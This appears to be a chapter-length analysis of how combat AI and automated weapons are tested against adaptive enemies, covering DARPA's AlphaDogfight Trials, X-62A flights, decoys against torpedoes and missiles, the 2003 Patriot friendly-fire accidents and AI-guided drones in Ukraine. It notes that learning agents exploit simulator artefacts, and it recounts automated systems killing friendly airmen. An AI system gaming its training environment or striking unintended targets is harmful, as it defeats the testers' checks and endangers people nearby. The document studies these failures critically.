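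### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, chose eight teams to write programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended with three days of public matches in August 2020.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that the organisers, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, gave the teams before the competitions. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A scripted opponent chose prepared responses according to the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy would overshoot. The most advanced had learned by self-play. In the first two competitions and on the first day of the finals, the teams faced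 the laboratory's programs, which were much the same opponents they had been able to practise against.

The teams' programs then fought each other in matches of 20 bouts, with a bout counted as a draw if both aircraft survived for five minutes. Heron Systems, a newcomer to defence work, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17 to 2 in one semifinal. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2 in the other, then lost the final to Heron 16 to 4. Finally, Heron's program beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5 to 0. The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

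The programs had perfect information. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Lockheed's entry, reports that the simulator supplied the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health without sensor error. A program could act on these figures 50 times a second. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset meant to show him matching information, but he had to read it while flying. Neither side could hide or send out a false signal, so the contest excluded all countermeasures against sensors.

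The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

An aircraft therefore did damage five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500, which favored a program that could aim precisely at close range. Heron's program was especially good at forward gun attacks, in which the two aircraft fly towards each other. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle from which they may fire the gun. Banger had formed his habits over years of following those rules, which did not bind the program.

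This makes the match a less fair comparison of skill, but it is still relevant to war, because a real enemy would not follow American training rules either. In a sense the program beat Banger the way an adaptive enemy beats a weapon, by doing things his training had not prepared him for. However, it had not studied him, and it flew aggressively against everyone.

### Five bouts to find a weakness

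Banger could adapt. He began by flying as the rules had taught him, then tried to work out the program's methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he survived longer in each bout, but DeMay and colleagues write that he got through the opening passes only in the last one, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning. The Next Web (2020) described him diving to 13,000 feet to try to draw the program towards the ground. For a few seconds the program could not get its gun low enough to shoot, but then it got behind him again and won.

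Five bouts are a small sample. A program that beat Banger only 55 per cent of the time would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. But he never hit the program's aircraft, so the match was almost certainly not that close. His lack of time to learn is a more serious problem. Kellin Pelrine needed records of a trained attacker's games to learn how to beat KataGo, while Banger had only his own defeats to study. Letting several pilots practise for a month against a copy of Heron's program would have been a much better test of whether people could learn to beat it.

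Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA official in charge, was cautious about the result. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said, and he suggested that the AI might have relied on some artefact of the simulator. An agent that learns by trial and error will use whatever works in the simulator, whether or not it would work in the air.

### When one company's program meets another's

Lockheed's program had three networks, each trained separately in a different style of fighting. One maneuvered for a controlling position behind the enemy, one took aggressive shots and one took cautious shots. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. The program could therefore adapt during a fight, but only by switching between styles it had learned beforehand.

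It trained against 30 opponents as well as against itself. Some were scripted, some were its own earlier versions, and some imitated the other teams' programs. To decide which version to enter, the company ran each against three in-house opponents, for 100 bouts apiece. These are the wins minus losses for three of the versions:

| Version | Against an early version | Against the cautious shooter | Against the aggressive shooter |
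|---|---|---|---|
| 9b | 49 | 36 | 49 |
| 10 | 43 | 12 | 36 |
| 11b | 47 | 43 | 36 |

The company entered 9b, which had the best total. If it had tested only against the cautious shooter, it would have preferred 11b. Even among programs from one laboratory, the choice of opponent changed which version looked best.

9b won 191 of the 300 bouts and lost 57, so it won 77 per cent of those that had a winner. Against Heron in the final it won 20 per cent. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this large drop. Heron may have had the better program, and the starting positions also differed. Every bout in the final began with neither side at an advantage, while the in-house tests mixed good, bad and neutral starts. In those tests, the first version also beat an opponent listed as the same version 58 to 18, which is odd because each scenario was flown from both sides and the wins and losses should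 have been about equal.

Testers would need two opponents that were equally good against everyone else, and would have to let the program train against only one of them, to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of strength. Still, the final shows why a maker's own win rate is a poor guide to how its program will do against an unknown combat algorithm. Two companies can each build a program that wins 77 per cent of its practice fights, but when the two programs meet, at least one must win far less often than it did in practice.

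Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructors' course 5 to 0, according to Pope and colleagues. It had just lost to Heron by a wide margin. A human expert was evidently too easy an opponent to show the difference between the two programs, at least under the simulator's rules.

Even a change of graphics processor could alter the result. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by around one part in a million between processor models, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. Since the program acted 50 times a second, the errors built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by training the program on values cut to a fixed number of decimal places. The fault was accidental, and the team noticed it only because it happened to run the program on a different kind of chip.

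### From the simulator to the air

DARPA and the US Air Force began flying AI programs in December 2022 on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that also carries human pilots. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from the simulations, as the programme's staff had expected.

In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the aircraft flew at up to 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, sometimes nose to nose. The AI flew defensively at first, then attacked, and in some scenarios it started at a disadvantage. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored it and never had to take control. Officials declined to say how often it won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such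 programs safely, and the flights succeeded in this.

These flights are weaker evidence about an enemy who wants to deceive the AI, because the AI received the position of the human's aircraft over a data link, and no enemy will provide that. According to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, the Air Force later disclosed that the two aircraft had exchanged data the whole time. The programme's manager had explained in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* that the plan had always been to share information about each aircraft's state this way, which is a sensible precaution when two jets are flying at each other.

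Over two weeks, the human side had more time to adapt than Banger did, but the AI side was changing too. The pilots in the X-62A switched between different programs during the tests, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software in flight. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight, according to a statement from Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A flies. An air force that could update its software this quickly in wartime would be hard to keep up with. But because the software kept changing, the overall result, even if the Air Force published it, would not show how well any single program performed as a pilot learned its tactics.

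### The flights of 2025 and 2026

Later trials have dealt with part of the problem, because the AI no longer always relies on its opponent for information.

| Trial | Opponent | How the AI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | Data link between the aircraft |
| Swedish Gripen E, June 2025 | Gripen D with a human pilot | The Gripen E's own sensors |
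| Have Remy, late 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | T-38 jet trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

The Gripen trial tested Centaur, an AI made by Helsing, in combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that the test team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data that the aircraft would normally receive from commanders. Losing that data is realistic, since an enemy might jam the link, but the testers rather than an enemy chose which conditions to vary.

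In Have Remy, students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin on programs that dodge incoming missiles. They trained the programs in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, according to Aerospace America. A program trained in many slightly different simulations should handle the real world as just another variation. This seems to have worked, as Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the skills carried over to the X-62A in more than 100 test points. It also reports that engineers could reproduce the AI's behaviour in the simulator and send out corrected software within hours.

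According to Defense One (2026), the test used a real aircraft, which responded to a simulated warning of a ground-launched missile without any action by the pilot. The trial therefore tested whether a program could fly a real jet as well as it flew a simulated one, not whether it could escape a missile whose makers had studied how it escapes. Randomising the simulation has a similar limit, because it varies quantities the engineers included, such as wind or missile speed, but can't produce a kind of missile guidance that nobody modelled.

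Have Heat came closest to a fight against an uncooperative opponent. The X-62A's AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept the T-38. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, dates the tests to April 2026, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Radio jamming does not affect infrared sensors, as The War Zone points out.

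Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Even if every attempt succeeded, the system might still fail one time in ten, since a system with that failure rate would have about a 6 per cent chance of 27 successes in a row. Any such rate would also apply only to intercepting a T-38 under the conditions of those eight flights, whereas an enemy would try to hide from the infrared sensor or mislead it.

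The Air Force is meanwhile moving from a single test aircraft towards a fleet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying a standard F-16, one of a group the Air Force had converted for such tests. In the same month, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an Air Force combat drone had fired a real air-to-air missile. By September AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, and the next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The Air Force still expects people to authorise lethal attacks by these drones, in which case they would not be autonomous weapons. The trials are therefore better evidence of how well AI can fly and fight than of how well it selects targets.

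James Valpiani, who ran the DARPA programme and had earlier commanded the test pilot school, said in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far it can be trusted in the confusion of modern war. Nobody more closely involved seems to have claimed that the flights settled those questions.

### Marines under a cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book on AI and military power, Paul Scharre tells the best-known story about people outwitting a military AI. DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while a group of Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected.

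All eight Marines evaded detection by the robot because it had learned to detect walking people and none of them looked like one. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree.

This story is an anecdote. To produce a measured result, the engineers would have had to count how often the robot detected Marines who walked up to it normally on the same day, then repeat the challenge with other Marines in other places. Detection systems have since improved, and engineers who have heard the story can add somersaults and cardboard boxes to the training data.

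The episode still illustrates how easily people can find a weakness, since the Marines had no copy of the program and did not run thousands of trials. They did have an unusual advantage, because the robot had been trained on their own movements and they knew exactly what the training data contained. An enemy would seldom know that much, though it could reasonably guess that the makers of a detection system had trained it mostly on people walking.

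The Marines also had an easy task, because they only needed the robot to fail to detect them, and almost any strange appearance might have been enough. To make an armed robot attack a particular wrong target, an enemy would have to know what the robot recognises as a soldier and make someone or something else look like that.

### A war game with thinking machines

Flight trials put one program in one aircraft. Researchers have used war games to study what whole governments might do when both sides have autonomous systems. In these games, people play out a crisis according to rules and a referee's judgement.

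Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players took the parts of governments in a fictional crisis in East Asia, with the United States and Japan opposing China. They could decide how much autonomy to give their forces, and they switched forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack that killed people would require a response.

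The signalling is perhaps the most interesting result, because the border model leaves it out by assuming that each side keeps its program secret. Players wanted the other side to know that they had handed control to machines, since this showed that they could no longer easily back down. But that also makes an accident harder to stop. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, yet these players sometimes chose to do so. This is only weak evidence against his view, because giving up control is easier in a game than in a real crisis.

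The accidental escalation is weaker evidence than it looks, because no real combat algorithms took part and people had to decide how the machines would behave. If the designers of a game believe that autonomous systems react too fast for humans to stop them, the game is likely to produce a crisis in which that happens, so it can't confirm the belief. It can still show how people respond to such a crisis and reveal choices the designers hadn't thought of, and the signalling may have been one of these. This war game also had only one group of players and one scenario, so it can't show how often a real crisis would go the same way.

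### Opponents on the same side

In *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), Andrew Ilachinski, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, complained that the US military's test practice was limited to "closed, scripted environments". Official policy already required autonomous weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, but he argued that the tests did not account for this. Flights since then have gone well beyond scripts, as human pilots have flown against the AI in real aircraft and could react to what it did.

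But those pilots were on the same side as the AI's engineers, and both groups wanted the test to end safely. In published trials, no group of pilots or engineers has had a frozen copy of a combat program, a few months to study it and a reward for making it fail. Armed forces may well run harder tests in secret, since publishing an aircraft's weaknesses would help their enemies. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, so the public record is a poor guide to how good these programs are and how thoroughly anyone has tried to break them.

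Each bout in the AlphaDogfight Trials had only two aircraft, so a program could shoot at nothing but its enemy, and even a determined opponent could not have caused an unintended engagement. To test for unintended engagements, the organisers would have had to add at least an airliner or a friendly fighter.

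## Guided weapons and air defence in war before machine learning

Weapons in war have to work among friends, neutrals and enemies who try to mislead them. Since the Second World War, armed forces have used weapons that follow fixed rules to pick a target or steer towards one. These weapons adapt only by responding to their sensors. Battle records show how enemies learned to mislead them, and accident inquiries show how they can fail even when no enemy is trying to mislead them.

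### The acoustic torpedo of 1943

Most torpedoes in the Second World War ran in a straight line, so the crew had to predict where the target would be. In September 1943 German submarines (U-boats) began using a type that homed on sound. It set off on a straight course, then turned towards a ship's propellers once it was close enough to detect their noise. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, its designers meant it to home on sounds of around 24.5 kilohertz, which matched the propeller noise of an escort ship travelling at 10 to 18 knots.

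Escorts, the warships that protected convoys of merchant ships, had until then been poor targets because they were small and fast, and often headed straight at the U-boat. The new torpedo made their speed a disadvantage, because a faster ship is louder. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis from around the end of the war, reports that the Allies had not thought of escorts as the intended target until prisoners told them.

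In other ways the Allies were well prepared. By early 1943 they had intelligence that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, and in May the British estimated that it travelled at 20 knots and could home from as far as 1,000 yards. Ships already cleared acoustic mines by towing a pair of steel bars that banged together as water flowed between them. An escort could tow the same sort of noise-maker to draw the torpedo away from its own propellers.

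The British version was 20 decibels louder than a ship. Sound pressure is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a source 20 decibels louder is equally loud from ten times as far away. With the noise-maker 200 yards behind the ship, a torpedo between the two would receive more sound from the ship only within about 18 yards of it.

This assumes that the torpedo was equally sensitive in all directions, as American analysts did when they concluded that one noise-maker was enough. The British suspected that it could barely detect sounds from behind, so that its own propellers would not drown out the target. If it was 30 decibels less sensitive astern, which the analysts later thought realistic, a torpedo that overtook the noise-maker would receive a louder signal from the ship once it was only about 50 yards past. The British therefore decided to tow two noise-makers side by side, about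 100 yards apart. Prisoners then wrongly said that the microphones were along the torpedo's sides, which encouraged the Americans to rely on one noise-maker.

The Allies faced something like a very simple version of Sharkey's problem of an unknown combat algorithm. They knew the general rule, but whether their countermeasure would work depended on one detail they didn't know.

The first attacks came on 20–22 September 1943, against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. HMS Lagan was closing in on a suspected U-boat when a torpedo blew off her stern. In all, the U-boats sank three escorts and six merchant ships. Acoustic torpedoes hit Lagan and at least two of the three escorts sunk. Family Heritage's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* reports that the Canadian navy developed its own noise-maker within five days. That was fast, but the Allies had already been studying the problem for months. By the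 end of the year escorts were equipped to tow noise-makers, which remained the standard defence against the torpedo until the war ended.

In October, according to *Sixth Period*, a history of that phase of the U-boat war, the torpedo had "singularly little success". Convoys were also avoiding the U-boats, U-boat crews were attacking less aggressively, and aircraft sank 17 of the 22 U-boats lost in the northern Atlantic that month, so the noise-makers may not have been the reason.

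Both sides needed to know what worked in order to adapt, but neither could measure its results well, so both were partly guessing. A German order claimed that U-boats had sunk 12 escorts in the September battle, four times the true number. Encouraged by such reports, the Germans increased their force in the Atlantic from about 50 U-boats to about 75 for October and suffered a heavy defeat. The Allies usually noticed only the torpedoes that hit, and often couldn't tell whether those were acoustic.

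### What the torpedo could still do

The torpedo remained dangerous despite the countermeasures. In February 1944 one sank HMS Woodpecker, an escort in a group that had been destroying U-boats at an unusually high rate. It is unclear whether the ship was towing a noise-maker.

The torpedo also did harm when it missed, because defending against it hampered the escorts. The towed noisemaker made an escort less manoeuvrable, interfered with its sonar and warned the U-boat that it was coming. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the torpedo's homing range by about four-fifths, but left the ship more exposed to ordinary torpedoes. A U-boat that carried both types was in much the same position as the weapon's owners in the seeker game, since a defence against one type could make the other more effective.

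German designers responded with a later version, the T11, which according to NavWeaps was less affected by the noise-maker. It apparently came too late, or in too small numbers, to make much difference, since the Allies kept towing noise-makers until the end of the war. Ships at 20 knots could outrun the torpedo, but repeated rumours of a 30-knot version made Allied sailors doubt this.

Germany used the torpedo for 20 months, but the Allies had their main countermeasure widely in service after three or four. The Allies knew about the torpedo well before they met it, so better secrecy might have delayed the countermeasure. The makers of a modern weapon can hope to hide a software change more easily than a new kind of torpedo, but changing software may also be an enemy's fastest way to respond.

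### Anti-ship missiles in 1973 and 1982

Radar-guided missiles led to a similar contest. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet Styx missiles, which used their own radar to find a ship near the end of their flight. Israel then equipped its small missile boats with electronic jammers and with chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar and can look like a ship.

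Israeli and Syrian boats fought near the Syrian port of Latakia on the night of 6–7 October 1973. The Syrians' Styx missiles had about twice the range of the Israelis' Gabriel missiles, so the Syrians could fire first. But the Styx relied on radar echoes, and the Israelis defeated it by producing false echoes with electronic deception and decoys. The Israeli boats then closed in and sank five Syrian vessels without losing any of their own. Israel had had six years to prepare since the loss of the Eilat, whereas the war ended within three weeks, which gave the missile's makers no real chance to respond.

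A buyer who judged the Styx by its success in 1967 would have badly overestimated it. Firing from 40 kilometres away did not help much either, because the enemy could still deceive the missile.

The French-made Exocet, which Argentina used against British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, also switched on a radar near the end of its flight. On 4 May Argentine aircraft fired two. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, which had not fired chaff, and killed 20 people. On 25 May Argentine aircraft fired two more. British warships put up chaff and escaped, but the attack hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship with no decoys that was carrying helicopters and supplies. Twelve people died and the ship was lost.

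In the usual explanation, chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and they flew on until their radars found something else. The chaff protected the ships that used it but did not destroy the missiles, so what happened next depended on what else was nearby. A missile that selects its target by radar echo could have turned towards a fishing boat just as readily.

This is the closest of the old cases to Sharkey's claim that enemies would trick a weapon into striking unintended targets, but the match is only partial, because the British did not choose the Atlantic Conveyor as the alternative target and Argentina was glad to sink her. It does show that someone can redirect a weapon without controlling where it goes. That may be nearly as dangerous to bystanders as deliberate trickery, and it requires much less skill.

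The Exocet's makers had no time to change it during the ten-week war, and France had stopped deliveries to Argentina. Argentine forces instead adapted by moving ship-launched Exocets onto land, and hit the destroyer HMS Glamorgan with one on 12 June. The missile was an existing type, but the British now had to expect launches from land as well.

### Patriot and the Tornado

In the accidents with the American Patriot system in 2003, friendly systems interacted in ways that their users had not foreseen. No enemy had adapted, and no inquiry blamed anything that Iraq had done to mislead the system.

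A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies what the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

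Patriot performed that main task well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine missiles as destroyed.

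In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry.

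The computer recognised an anti-radiation missile partly by its flight path. Its programmers had written the criteria to cover the many types that exist around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were therefore very broad, and the descending Tornado met them.

A system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the crew could not have known. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

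That may have been because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

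The inquiry identified eight groups of contributory factors, including the Tornado's assigned route, which was planned without regard to the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. As in Perrow's normal accidents, several of the failures look harmless on their own. A Tornado with a failed IFF set could have flown safely past a battery with narrower criteria, and the broad criteria would not have endangered an aircraft whose IFF was working.

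A person approved the launch against the Tornado, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But that person had little information from outside the system.

### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. The pilot launched an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy air defence system.

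This incident is a small, real example of the border drone scenario described earlier, except that both sides were allies and a pilot made one of the decisions. The radar's lock appeared to threaten the F-16, and the pilot's response did endanger the battery. If the crew had detected the missile and fired at the aircraft that launched it, they would have been responding to a real attack but mistaking an ally for an enemy. The exchange stopped after one shot, which is some evidence for Horowitz's view that accidents need not escalate, though the damage to the radar may have helped stop it.

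### The F/A-18 and the missile that wasn't there

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

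On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. This type of Patriot interceptor uses its own radar to search for its target as it approaches. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

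If this account is right, a safeguard added after one accident helped cause the next. Standby mode prevented immediate launches, but it also gave the word "ready" a second meaning, which the officer was not thinking of.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version nobody meant to fire, but in Central Command's, people deliberately fired at what they thought was a missile. Hawley's own earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), also describes the jet as misclassified and doesn't mention a false track.

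Both explanations may be partly true. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets, which the system then matched with real aircraft nearby. The defence analyst John Pike adds that the army had never planned to operate so many Patriots near each other. Postol's explanation is a hypothesis made without access to the classified evidence.

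It would explain why agreement between the two batteries was so misleading. If each battery independently makes a certain error once in 1,000 cases, both will make it together once in a million. But if the same interference or software causes both errors, the second report adds almost no information.

The Patriots, the Tornado and the F-16 all belonged to allies. Unlike the opposing armies that Altmann and Sauer describe, these allies could have tested their systems together and shared the designs, but the surprises still happened. Enemy systems should be harder to predict, although friendly ones have more chances to interfere with each other because they operate close together for weeks.

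### Two errors in how many chances?

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricides were therefore 18 per cent of engagements, a share Hawley calls unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Some 60 batteries were in the field, and the Defense Science Board estimates that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate per opportunity tiny.

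All these figures describe the same two accidents. The 18 per cent depends on how few missiles Iraq fired. If it had fired 900 and Patriot had still made only two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent, but the same number of airmen would have died. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 50 per cent.

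According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which nearly everything approaching a battery would be hostile. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. This is a clear case of distribution shift that no one caused deliberately. Hawley traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where designers had little reason to worry about hitting a friendly aircraft, such as a Tornado, returning to base.

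Case histories like these can establish that a kind of failure happens, and often how it happens, but not how common it is, because fatal accidents lead to inquiries while near misses mostly don't. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but no published count includes them. The number of successes is also uncertain. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles in that war, while a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had shot down no more than four of 47. Patriot's record against Iraqi missiles in 2003 was very different, but those missiles were easier targets than the Scuds, many of which broke up in flight.

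### A fault that testers had already found

Hawley reports that operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews' training did not cover it. He had warned about reliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The Defense Science Board notes that IFF had also performed badly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

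The army's own inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. This complicates part of Sharkey's case, that a human operator will notice when a machine behaves oddly. The operators had to notice within a minute, after long uneventful periods, and their training had taught them that the machine was right.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force immediately stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily for the coalition, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. After nine missiles had failed to put Patriot out of action and a few accidents had largely done so, an adaptive enemy might have seen an opportunity.

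The army later changed the software, added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. These changes probably helped, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and the crew faced a situation they had not trained for.

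## AI-guided drones and missile defence in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, each side has been trying to make the other's weapons fail, whereas no enemy was trying to mislead the Patriot system when the accidents of 2003 happened. Both sides have responded partly by using software aboard the weapon to do the pilot's work. The war has produced far more evidence about machine guidance and adaptive enemies than any trial has, but much of it comes from manufacturers and the two governments, who publicise successes more readily than failures.

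### What the software does and what people still do

Many of the weapons are small drones that a pilot steers by live video and crashes into a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes several tasks that software had begun to take over.

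Where jamming blocks satellite signals, software can work out a drone's position by comparing its camera's images with stored pictures of the ground. Software can also recognise targets. A kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, marks objects in the video that resemble infantry, tanks or artillery, and can also identify civilian cars and minivans.

Drones have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of the flight, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch, and the software tracks the target and steers the drone into it. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module that does this and costs $50 to $100.

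A drone with all these functions is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target. In early 2025 people generally planned the mission, searched for targets and decided what to attack. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone, has reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that each flight came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages. A person mostly steers the drone's final approach by hand. Engineers adapt the recognition software to new enemy tactics by retraining it between missions.

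By late 2026 some drones could do more without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. It can pick out a target and finish the attack under jamming, with or without a pilot. But McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reported in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported the same month that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

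Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also repeats a drone engineer's claim that ten drones with no link to any operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier. People flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Even if this account is accurate, it doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody could watch what each drone attacked or flew past.

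### From jamming to onboard guidance

The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for battlefields like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. The X2 met those requirements, but it used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 Russian jamming cut its range and broke its link with the pilot. Skydio itself gave this account to CSIS. Manufacturers seldom volunteer such failures, though Skydio added that it had warned of the problem. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

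A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or satellite navigation signals. Russian forces use large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a valuable vehicle within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, and the pilot has no control during this final approach, when steering matters most.

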